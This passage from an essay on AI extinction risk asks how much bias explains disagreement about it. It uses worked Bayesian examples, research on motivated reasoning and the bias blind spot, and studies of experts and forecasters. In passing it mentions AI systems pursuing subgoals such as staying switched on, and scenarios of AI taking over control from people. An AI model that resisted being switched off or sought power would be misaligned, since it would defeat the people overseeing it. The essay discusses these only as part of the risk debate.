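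Kelly's account helps to explain why accusations of bias about extinction don't resolve disagreements about the risk. Suppose bias is measured against the true probability. Anyone who firmly believes the risk is 20% then has what looks like a good reason to think that people who keep saying 0.1% are biased, and they have the same kind of reason to think it of her. Neither accusation adds anything to the original disagreement.

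The two sides can do better by choosing a standard they both accept. For instance, they might agree that a laboratory test of an AI model should count for as much when the model passes as when it fails. Someone could then catch either side breaking the rule without knowing how large the risk is. Breaking the rule still would not show that a side's conclusion is false. Kelly also argues that biased people can know things. A mother who would never believe her son guilty of a burglary still knows he is innocent if he was at dinner with her when it happened.

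### The false-alarm rate

We can quantify how much a belief's origin should matter, here with invented numbers. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that some risk is high, then learns that the people who study it have concluded that it is. How much should her estimate rise?

The weight to give a warning from people who study a risk depends on how often they would give the same warning if the risk were low. Suppose they conclude that a risk is high 90% of the time when it is, and 10% of the time when it isn't. If 100 out of 1,000 similar risks are high, they will warn about 90 of those and 90 of the other 900. Half of the 180 warnings are correct, so someone who hears one should raise her estimate from 10% to 50%.

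Now suppose that studying a risk makes people worry easily, so that they judge 60% of low risks to be high. They still raise the alarm about 90 of the 100 high risks, but also about 540 of the 900 low ones. Only 90 of the 630 alarms are correct, so her estimate should rise from 10% to about 14%.

| How often students of a low risk conclude that it is high | Outsider's estimate after hearing the alarm |
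|---|---|
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 60% | 14% |
| 90% | 10% |

The left-hand column shows the false-alarm rate, which is what the dispute over immersion is about. People who say immersion inflates worry think the rate is high, while those who say it provides knowledge think the rate is low. They could agree on everything else, including how often the field would notice a real danger, and still draw very different conclusions from the same worried experts.

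The calculation also shows that even if the experts' false-alarm rate is 90%, the outsider's estimate doesn't fall below the 10% she started with. At that rate, the alarm gives her no evidence either way. Her estimate would fall only if the experts raised the alarm more often when the risk was low than when it was high, which hardly anyone believes. Proof that safety researchers are hopelessly biased would therefore be a reason to ignore them, but not a reason to think that AI is safe.

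Much of what people say about each other's histories doesn't affect the outsider's estimate. If a researcher entered the field because his roommate did, that matters only if it changes how likely he would be to raise the alarm when the risk is high, or when it is low. Kekulé was presumably about as likely to dream of a snake whatever the shape of benzene, so his dream was no evidence of that shape, and all the evidence had to come from experiments.

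The same arithmetic applies to people who are inclined to be calm about a risk. Suppose the people who build a technology call it safe 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. If they say it is safe, the outsider should lower her estimate only from 10% to about 8%. If they say it is dangerous, she should raise it to 40%, because such builders seldom say so without cause. This is a good reason to be impressed when someone like Hinton changes his mind, although, as with anyone who changes their mind, she should also ask how many of his colleagues did not change theirs.

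A researcher inclined to worry is likewise most informative when he concludes that a risk is low. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 risks are high, and that the people who study them call 10 of those low. If they also raise false alarms about 60% of the 900 low risks, they call the other 360 low. Only 10 of the 370 risks they call low are then high, so someone who hears them say there is little to fear should lower her estimate from 10% to below 3%.

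So far the field has counted as a single source of evidence. If a second group with a false-alarm rate of 10% studied the risk separately and reached the same conclusion, the outsider's estimate would rise from 50% to 90%. But if the second group had formed its opinion by listening to the first, the estimate would stay at 50%, however large the group was.

It would be very useful to know the real false-alarm rate, but that requires counting both the predictions of doom that failed and the dangers that people studied and then dismissed, as physicists dismissed the possibility that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. People often try to establish the rate from failed predictions alone, and few writers list the dismissed dangers. Fifty false alarms would be a terrible record out of 60 harmless risks and a good one out of 5,000.

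Some warnings that look like false alarms may have been correct. In the late 1990s, programmers warned that many computers would fail on January 1, 2000, because they stored the year as two digits. Companies and governments spent billions of dollars on repairs, and when the day came, very little went wrong. An outsider who counts this as a foolish panic will get a higher false-alarm rate from the same history than one who counts it as a disaster that people prevented.

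### People who cannot check the argument

"Just look at the arguments" is good advice for Pinker and Alexander, who have the time and training to follow it. Most people have neither, and Alexander once explained why they may be right to ignore a convincing argument. In his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, he describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history to fit his theory of cosmic catastrophes. Alexander found him persuasive, then found Velikovsky's critics so persuasive that he couldn't believe he had been taken in. When he read the replies to the critics, he changed his mind again.

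He decided that feeling convinced was worthless in that field, and that he should believe what most historians believe. In terms of the calculation above, bad arguments about ancient history convinced him about as often as good ones did, so being convinced by one was no evidence that it was right. Someone who agrees with Alexander's letter on Monday and with Pinker's on Tuesday has reason to suspect the same about herself.

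Such a reader has to judge sources, whereas Lewis's rule was meant for someone who has an argument in front of him and declines to examine it. If a stranger merely says that a bridge is unsafe, we have no argument to examine, so it is sensible to ask whether he is an engineer and whether he owns a ferry that competes with the bridge.

In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) says that the rationalist community, though devoted to clear thinking, incubated stories of salvation, abusive experiments, race science and a fondness for autocracy. He thinks this history matters because people who came out of that community are now asking for the public's trust on AI. It is fair to raise this history in reply to anyone who says, "Trust us, we have studied this," but it does not rebut any particular argument about AI.

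Even when we judge a source, only some of its history is useful. If a group has often believed grand stories that turned out to be false, its false-alarm rate is probably high, and the outsider should allow for that. It is much less clear how her estimate should change when she hears that some of its members have unusual love lives. Alexander had good reason to resent the remark about "unconventional lifestyles", whoever made it.

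Two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, showed a good way to judge a source. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) first defended Coxon against people who were calling him a Democratic operative, without real evidence, or an entry-level employee, which was absurd. He then argued that Coxon, after about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, could testify to what many people there were thinking, but was not in a position to know whether humans would still exist in five years. Marcus thought Coxon was wrong about humanity's survival.

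An outsider can follow this method without understanding how developers train language models or guessing at anyone's motives. When Coxon says that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone, she can largely take his word for it. But the method fails where she needs it most, because nobody is in a position to know the probability of extinction the way Coxon knows what his colleagues have said.

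If she then discounts everyone with a motive, she will have nobody left who has studied the question. Company researchers have shares, safety groups have donors, and Johnston found commercial and political interests behind many of the attacks on both. Even an independent professor may have spent ten years telling reporters that the danger is nonsense, or that it is real.

C. S. Lewis criticized the Freudians and Marxists of his day for explaining other people's beliefs by their neuroses or social class. If such influences discredit every belief, he pointed out, they discredit Freudianism and Marxism too. If they discredit only some, we can find out which only by reasoning about the beliefs themselves.

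An outsider who trusts nobody still has the 10% estimate of the risk she started with, which may have come from a film or a friend who seemed sensible. If a doubtful origin is enough to dismiss the experts' estimates, it is enough to dismiss hers too. She would also need a reason to change her estimate to zero.

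## Can people detect their own bias?

An outsider who suspects that her estimate of existential risk came from a film will probably ask herself whether she has been fair, as will a researcher who suspects that his came from his colleagues. Psychologists have spent about fifty years testing how far people can trust their own answers to that question, mostly by giving them evidence they would rather not accept and recording how they respond. The experiments dealt with coffee, guns and the death penalty rather than extinction. Psychologists could therefore show different people the same evidence and change only its conclusion, which nobody can do with extinction.

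### How wishes affect the weighing of evidence

Kunda argues that people's wishes influence what they look for and how hard they test what they find. In one experiment she reviews, psychologists persuaded some participants that introversion was desirable and others that extraversion was. The first group was quicker to remember times they had acted like introverts and slower to remember times they had acted like extraverts. But the effect was limited, since extraverts in a related experiment who had learned to admire introversion still called themselves extraverts, only a little less so.

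Kunda studied how critically people judge evidence by giving them an article that described caffeine as a serious health risk for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found the article less convincing than women who drank little. Coffee drinking made no difference among men, who had nothing to fear from the article, or among women when the article described the risk as mild.

In a later experiment, people with a reason to reject a caffeine study listed fewer strengths in its methods and rated the methods as less sound. They could still tell the study's better parts from its worse ones. A person can therefore read closely, criticize the right things, and still rate everything slightly too low. An AI researcher who reads that a new model behaved well in testing may correctly pick out the weakest experiment in the report and take this as proof that he has read it fairly.

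### The death penalty experiment

The best-known study of this kind is *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford students and picked 48 with firm views on the death penalty, half for and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared neighboring states. The researchers switched which method went with which result, so a difference in method could not by itself explain how either side reacted.

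*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) repeated the procedure with 118 people recruited online in 2014. In both experiments, participants rated how well each study had been done, from −8 to 8.

| Average rating | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
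| Study that found none | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

The pattern held after 35 years and in a very different group of people. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found it in essays on two controversial issues.

The second claim by Lord and his colleagues, which became at least as famous, was that the same mixed evidence seemed to have driven the two sides further apart. After reading both studies, supporters of the death penalty said they had become more favorable to it, by 1.5 points on average, and opponents said they had become less favorable, by 1.7.

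This claim has held up much less well. The students reported how much their own opinions had changed, but nobody compared their opinions before and after. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that made this comparison has found the two sides moving apart. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that people sometimes become more extreme after reading mixed evidence, but not often.

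The original experiment also had no control group, since every student read both studies. When Guess and Coppock randomly gave people different amounts of evidence for and against the death penalty, both sides tended to move toward the evidence they got. The same happened with videos about the minimum wage. After an adjustment for people's backgrounds and starting positions, videos in favor of an increase raised the minimum wage that Republicans wanted by about 80 cents an hour, and videos against it lowered that wage by about a dollar. For Democrats, the increase was about $1.50 and the decrease about $1.40. On gun control, the evidence hardly moved anyone, but there was almost no sign of people moving in the opposite direction from the evidence.

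So people judge unwelcome evidence harshly and are still somewhat persuaded by it. They also seem to be bad at judging how their own opinions have changed. Participants in the 2014 experiment said they had moved even further apart than the Stanford students had, but Guess and Coppock got a different result when they compared the same people's opinions before and after. A researcher who says that reading the skeptics has only strengthened her worry may be wrong about how the reading affected her.

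### Unequal scrutiny without a motive

Someone with no preference for either answer could have produced the ratings in the table, even though they look biased. Suppose a supporter is 90% sure that the death penalty deters murder. She thinks half of all studies on the subject are sound and get the right answer, while the other half are so flawed that their results are no better than a coin toss. If a study finds deterrence, she should put the chance that it is sound at 64%. If it finds none, she should put that chance at only 17%, because she expects a sound study to find deterrence. An opponent who is 90% sure of the opposite should give the reverse ratings.

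People judge arguments and evidence by what they already believe all the time, and usually they are right to. A physicist who hears that a student has measured something moving faster than light suspects a loose cable. Edwards (1996) uses the term "prior belief effect" for the tendency to find arguments convincing when they fit what one already believes. The term leaves open whether people want those beliefs to be true.

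The same arithmetic also limits how much the supporter can discount the unwelcome study. She thinks it is probably flawed, but it should still lower her confidence from 90% to 75% because it might be sound. If she then reads a similar study that finds deterrence, her confidence should return to 90%, but no higher. It can be reasonable for her to doubt unwelcome evidence, but not to ignore it entirely unless she is certain that it is worthless.

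Smokers in the 1960s found the American government's report on smoking less persuasive than nonsmokers did, but Kunda pointed out that they may already have thought smoking less dangerous before they read it. Her coffee experiment was an early attempt to avoid this problem. Men and women presumably had similar beliefs about caffeine, so if only the women who consumed a lot of it resisted the article, their earlier beliefs were probably not the reason.

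Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued in 2020 that much of the research on political bias can't separate bias from the effect of prior beliefs. In a typical experiment, Democrats and Republicans read evidence that suits one party, and each group trusts the evidence that suits its own. But the two groups also start with different beliefs about the facts, and experimenters can't assign those beliefs at random as they do the evidence. A Republican who doubts a study in favor of gun control may be protecting his party, or he may have read ten other studies that found the opposite.

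In *The Fake News Effect*, the economist Michael Thaler found a way to separate the two. He asked about a thousand Americans factual questions on subjects such as crime and immigration. Each person gave an answer they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then got a message that the true figure was higher or lower than their answer. The message came from either a source that always told the truth or one that always lied, and they had to estimate the chance that it came from the truthful one.

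He had just said that higher and lower were equally likely, so neither message should have surprised him, and he should have answered 50% either way. His earlier beliefs couldn't justify any other answer, because his guess had already taken them into account. But people trusted the source more when its message suited their party. The method depends on people being able to name a true midpoint, which few of us ever have to do, but the result is still better evidence that wishes affect judgment than anything in the death penalty experiment.

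A person whose doubts follow from her earlier beliefs hasn't shown that she is unbiased, either. Her wishes may have shaped those beliefs years ago, in which case she could reason perfectly from them and still be wrong. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) say it is still an open question how to tell whether a bias comes from motives or from something else. They add that nobody can identify a biased judgment without some idea of what an unbiased one would look like. Thaler could calculate the unbiased answer, 50%, but nobody can do that for the risk of extinction.

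### Does skill at reasoning help?

Many people who write about existential risk are unusually good with numbers, so it matters whether this skill protects them from bias. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) reported that it makes bias worse. The study gave 1,111 Americans a small table of results from an invented experiment. In one version, 223 people who used a new skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 of those who didn't use it got better and 21 got worse. Most people see that 223 is the largest number and decide that the cream works. But 75% of the users improved, compared with 84% of the others, so the cream seems to have done harm.

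Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about cities that had or hadn't banned people from carrying concealed handguns. Across all versions, 59% of participants got the answer wrong. Among participants in the top tenth for skill with numbers, 75% were right about the cream but only 57% were right about the handgun ban.

People did better on the problem about guns when the correct answer suited their politics. This advantage was 25 percentage points among the less numerate and 45 among the highly numerate. Kahan and colleagues concluded that highly numerate people worked the problem out properly when their first impression conflicted with their politics, and otherwise accepted that impression. However, the 20-point difference between the two groups had a margin of error of 16 points.

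Other researchers have mostly been unable to reproduce this result. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) counts one independent team that succeeded, in Australia, six that failed and three that got mixed results. One of the failures, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022), found that Democrats and Republicans were about equally good at reading tables on masks, vaccines and lockdowns.

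Kahan and Peters objected that the failed attempts had used small, unrepresentative samples. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on Kahan's blog, asked whether one of these attempts was a convincing replication. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore got one of the original researchers to agree in advance that their sample was representative enough. They tested 2,355 Americans on five topics, using the numbers from the original table.

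More numerate people answered correctly more often, by the same amount whether or not the correct answer suited their politics. On gun control, the subject of the original experiment, less numerate people showed, if anything, more partisan bias. People were still biased overall. They were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their side, and about 8 points more likely after the researchers adjusted for their prior beliefs.

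The best evidence no longer suggests that analytical skill makes a person more biased, but it doesn't suggest that the skill removes bias either. Unlike a table, the harder steps in an argument about extinction don't have a correct answer that a careful reader can work out.

### When opponents design the test together

Some psychologists think conservatives are more rigid than liberals, some think both sides are equally rigid, and some think extremists on either side are the most rigid. Each camp has published studies that support its view. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) brought together members of all three camps. People in an adversarial collaboration agree on how to investigate their disagreement.

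They began with a list of 44 ways to measure rigidity. Each expert in the group rated every measure, and they threw out any that even one of them considered flawed or slanted. The only measure left was how much people change their beliefs when they see evidence.

Across the two studies, 6,181 participants rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100. Different participants rated different statements, such as that the economy does better under Democratic presidents or that state economies do better under Republican governors. They then saw evidence for the statement, such as a sentence about research at a named university, and rated it again. Depending on the topic, 54% to 68% moved toward the evidence and 11% to 25% moved away from it.

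On a scale from −100 to 100, conservatives moved two or three points less than liberals on average. People with more extreme views also moved less, but a typical difference in extremism accounted for only about a point and a half. The former opponents agreed on these figures and that they were small, but not quite on what they meant. They wrote that supporters of two of the theories could each reasonably claim that the results favored their theory.

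An obvious weakness of the measure is that nobody knows how far participants should have moved. Someone who shifts five points after reading one sentence about a university study may be stubborn, or may be right to give one sentence so little weight. Some may also have moved because they guessed that the experimenters wanted them to. Even so, the result gives people reason to doubt that the other side of a dispute is much more closed-minded than their own. The earlier studies that found large differences often used measures that at least one of these experts thought unfair.

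### The bias blind spot

The evidence so far concerns groups. An experimenter can see that supporters of the death penalty, as a group, favored one study, but usually can't tell which of them were biased. Each participant has to judge that for himself, and people are bad at detecting their own bias.

Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named the bias blind spot in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002). They described several biases to Stanford students, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances, and asked how often the students and the average American showed them. The students thought themselves less biased than average. They were not simply boasting, because they claimed no such advantage for ordinary failings like procrastination.

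In another of their studies, students compared themselves with their classmates on various personal qualities, and most rated themselves above average. The researchers then explained that people tend to overrate themselves in this way, and asked the students who had rated themselves above average whether this tendency had affected their answers. Of those students, 63% said their ratings had been accurate, and another 13% said they had been too modest.

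The basic finding has replicated well. Subramanya Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) published their plans, then repeated two of the original studies in three experiments with 969 people. Participants again thought themselves less biased than others. They also thought themselves less prone to ordinary failings, but this gap was smaller, and the original study had not found one.

The bias blind spot can be detected only in a group's average, because half of any group can truthfully say that they are less biased than the typical member, and their answers alone don't show which half. However, when Irene Scopelliti and colleagues (2015) measured the blind spot in 661 people, only one reported being more biased than average.

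### Why looking inward fails

People check themselves for bias in an unreliable way, by recalling what they were thinking. Pronin and Matthew Kugler found in 2007 that people judge their own bias this way but judge other people's by how they act. For instance, a researcher worried about existential risk remembers lying awake over the arguments and hoping they were wrong. When she sees a skeptic dismiss a 40-page paper in one sentence, she concludes that she has been fair and he has not. The skeptic remembers his own years of patient reading and has seen her treat a paper of his in much the same way, so he concludes the opposite.

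Even accurate memories may not help a person detect her own bias. In an experiment from the 1970s, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The pair on the far right won 40% of the time and the pair on the far left 12%. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. The shoppers answered sincerely, but they had no memory of being influenced because the influence had never been a conscious thought.

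People seem to see their judgments as objective even when they know they used a biased method. In *People Claim Objectivity After Knowingly Using Biased Strategies* (2014), Katherine Hansen and colleagues had some participants judge paintings using a method the participants themselves rated as biased. Their judgments were biased, but the participants still described them as fairly objective. Someone who admits that he reads only one side of the AI debate may likewise still trust the risk estimate he formed from it.

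Intelligence doesn't help people detect their own bias either. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich (2012) tested students for several textbook reasoning errors and asked how likely they and others were to make them. The blind spot, the tendency to see oneself as less error-prone than others, was at least as large in more intelligent students, and if anything slightly larger. Students who thought themselves less prone to an error were no better at avoiding it. Scopelliti and colleagues found that the blind spot was largely unrelated to intelligence, which fits the finding that intelligence doesn't reduce it but not the hint that intelligent people have a larger one.

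They also found that people with a large blind spot gave less weight to advice and gained less from training meant to reduce bias. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that colleagues will correct him. If he is sure that he is fair, he will probably discount a friend who tells him otherwise, because he will think the friend is biased.

### What a feeling of fairness is worth

Feeling unbiased may be only weak evidence of being unbiased. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half the people in a field have let their wishes affect their estimates. If 95% of those people feel that they have been fair, and so do 99% of the others, then someone who feels fair should lower the chance that she is biased only from 50% to 49%. The feeling would be stronger evidence if biased people often noticed their bias, but the evidence above suggests that they seldom do. The same calculation applies to a safety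 researcher, an engineer at an AI company, and a professor who has never worried about AI.

Admitting to bias doesn't help a person much, because he still won't know how large it is or whether it raises or lowers his estimate of the risk. A safety researcher may want the danger to be real because he has worked on it for ten years, and want it to be imaginary because he has two small children. He can't calculate how much to correct his estimate by examining these wishes.

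Researchers who want to check their own bias about existential risk would do better to examine something they have done, such as a written record of their estimates, than to rely on introspection. They could find bias there even if they felt none, and so could a colleague. If a failed safety test raises their estimate of the danger and a passed test would have raised it too, they have made a mistake, whatever their motives, because two opposite results can't both be evidence for the same conclusion.

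A record can also reveal a problem when no single entry looks wrong. The supporter of the death penalty who began at 90% should have expected about three studies in ten to disagree with her. The chance that ten studies in a row would each leave her surer was about one in twenty. If that happens, either she was lucky, or she has been misjudging the studies, or someone, possibly she herself, has been choosing which ones she sees.

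## Does studying the risk make people more worried?

Knowing how study usually changes people's estimates would help a researcher judge whether immersion has changed her own. Nobody has run the most direct test, which would randomly assign half of a thousand people to work on extinction risk for five years and then ask everyone for an estimate. Researchers have run simpler tests, but the results mostly don't show whether studying the risk made people worried or worry led them to study it.

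### Surveys of experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts, mostly academics, how well they knew four AI safety terms. One was instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Nearly two-thirds had never heard of it or knew only the name.

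The least concerned experts knew these terms least well. Another of the terms was scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the experts who knew it at least fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it.

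The link is weak, though. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. The causation could also run the other way, because someone who already fears AI will read about it and come across the terms.

The terms also belong to a particular community. The most obscure of the four was "coherent extrapolated volition", the proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. An expert who knows that phrase well has probably spent time among people who use it, so Field's questions partly measure whom an expert spends time with. About ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship program that paid for the survey. They knew the terms best and worried most, and they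 could account for much of the small correlation.

The most concerned experts, however, were slightly less familiar than the others with ordinary machine learning concepts. Whether better-informed experts worry more therefore depends on the kind of knowledge they have.

AI Impacts, a research group, has run far larger surveys. Its *FAQ* lists surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 survey, which Alexander cites, shows that worry is common among people who publish on AI, but most of them are immersed in building AI rather than studying its dangers.

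It is also hard to know which researchers such surveys miss. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that the surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. A reader of one AI Impacts survey, which had a 15% response rate, complained instead that researchers who see little danger probably never opened the email. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, checked for this in the 2023 survey and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but nobody knows whether the researchers who didn't respond hold different opinions from those who did.

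Sorting the respondents by how much they had thought about extinction also wouldn't show whether thinking about it made them more worried, since people who already fear extinction have more reason to think about it.

### An evening at Harvard

Asking the same people twice removes part of this difficulty. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared people's views before and after the event.

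About 180 people attended the event, and 89 answered surveys both before and after it. They chose a probability range for extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, if AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60% before the event to 60–80% after it.

| How much they had heard of the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
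| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The bottom row is weak evidence that real experts saw flaws in the talk, because 20% of ten is only two people. If each had been as likely to go up as down, both would have gone down a quarter of the time. The people in this row also called themselves experts, and did so after the talk, when someone who had just heard nothing new might be more willing to claim expertise.

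Before the talk, people who had heard a great deal about the arguments were not significantly more worried than people who had heard a little. If study reliably raised worry, they should have been. But the audience was a very unusual group, and everyone in it had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Kestin and Soares point out that the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey answered 5% to a similar question. Newcomers who thought the idea silly would presumably have stayed at home, so those who came were probably more worried than most newcomers.

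The newcomers could have changed their views during that hour because they learned something. A good argument should change the views of people who haven't heard it but not of people who have, and the table shows roughly that pattern. A bad but persuasive argument would produce the same pattern. To tell the two apart, the organizers would have needed a second evening with an equally able skeptic, or a version of the talk without its strongest arguments.

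Newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, a larger increase than among people who knew the subject better. Kestin and Soares take this as further evidence that people had changed their beliefs. They may be right, but Kahneman and Klein's warning applies here, because people can come to find a story coherent within an hour without having nearly enough time to test it.

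Some of the increase in worry may not have been real. People who had just listened to Soares may have felt that they ought to sound more worried, even in an anonymous poll. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because the talk annoyed them, the second survey's average would overstate how worried the whole audience was. No comparison group heard a different talk.

### Headlines and short readings

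Random assignment avoids most of these problems. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed some participants headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

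In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, people who read headlines about catastrophe became more afraid of it. The headlines were randomly assigned, so they must have caused the difference. Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether such warnings distract people from present harms, and found that they don't. Even after reading the warnings, people worried more about biased decisions and lost jobs than about catastrophe.

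So exposure alone can raise worry, at least a little and for a while. A headline contains almost no argument, so these readers can't have learned much about how AI might kill anyone. They may have learned that serious people are worried, which is some evidence of the risk, but such worry spreads just as easily when the serious people are wrong. A person immersed in the subject reads thousands of these headlines. Their effects might add up, or the first few might cause nearly all of the increase.

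Field ran a smaller randomized test on the AI experts. They each stated their opinions, read one of four short texts, and then stated their opinions again. One text, by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, summarized the reasons for concern. Another was Bill Joy's warning about dangerous technologies in general, and a third was Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future. The fourth, included for comparison, was a magazine article about the misuse of AI that never mentioned extinction.

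Participants became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to rule out chance, and the texts had similar effects. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each text, and the reading took less than five minutes, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the result fits poorly with Field's suggestion that experts may be skeptical because nobody has explained the problem to them. If that were the reason, a clear explanation from a respected colleague should have some effect. Field answers that people may be defensive and find it hard to change a whole outlook. That is plausible, but it would mean that ignorance alone doesn't explain their calm.

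### The tournament of 2022

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which produced the 3% and 0.38% estimates of extinction from AI, spent months on the subject, far longer than five minutes of reading. From June to October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, and forecast dozens of nearer-term events. They saw one another's reasons and could earn money by persuading others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

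The experts were gloomier than the superforecasters about other dangers as well as AI. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the median expert said 6% and the median superforecaster 1%. One reader of the announcement worked out that experts put extinction by nuclear war at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. For AI, the experts' figure was about eight times as high. People who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others.

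This is hard to explain if the gap comes from special knowledge of AI, because arguments about machine goals don't apply to missiles. Studying any danger may make people fear it more, or dangerous subjects may attract fearful people. The superforecasters might also give low probabilities to anything that has never happened. Readers of the announcement noticed that experts on different dangers may also have shared a social circle and its habits of estimation, since about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

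The experts who finished were also an unusual sample. According to a comment on the announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The commenter suspected that those who stayed were especially open to strange ideas, since specialists don't usually spend a summer arguing with strangers about the end of the world.

Participants had their own explanations for why so few people changed their minds. Most discussion took place in written comments among people who knew each other only by username. One participant recalled that replies often took more than a week to arrive, by which point they had forgotten the question and had to rely on notes. The institute had already tried again, with fewer people and much more conversation, by the time Alexander complained that the skeptics had barely encountered the arguments.

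### Eight weeks with the other side

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the second attempt, an adversarial collaboration that ran through April and May 2023. They recruited eleven skeptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) from the tournament. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, had explained their forecasts well, and seemed pleasant to work with. The eleven concerned participants were safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well, and the organizers expected each to give a figure above 10%. Many came on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

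The organizers asked the skeptics to read a long series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history, and other material that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended. Most of the skeptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarize the other's view. Moderators sat in on about 35 of these calls and stepped in when online discussion turned combative. The organizers paid participants by the hour. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

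Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The concerned group's median was 250 times the skeptics' at the start and still about 170 times at the end. The skeptics' median rose, but their mean fell because the two most worried skeptics became less worried. It would be rash to conclude that 80 hours with the case for AI risk moved the skeptics in either direction.

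Such stubbornness is fairly normal. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. Most of those projects could run an experiment on the disputed point, whereas the skeptics and the concerned had only arguments and a few months of news.

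### The reasons people gave

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the skeptics' arguments don't seem to explain the whole drop. Three of the six gave politics as the reason. GPT-4 had just come out, governments and the public were starting to pay attention, and these participants now expected more regulation. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because of the growing public attention.

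Of the other three, one gave no reason. Another had been judging our own prospects by what happened to other human species after *Homo sapiens* appeared, and had learned that those species fared less badly than expected. The last said the discussions had drawn attention to futures in which AI takes over but leaves people alive, perhaps because it has some use for them. That participant's estimate fell from 65% to 55%, which is the clearest case of a worried person becoming less worried through the project itself.

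Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, one made no change, and one corrected a typing error. The largest rise in percentage points was from 0.4% to 1.1%. That skeptic had begun to worry that a fight might break out while AI systems were taking control but had not yet clearly won. Another skeptic raised their estimate after a conversation about instrumental convergence, then cut it below its starting point because they expected regulation to slow the technology.

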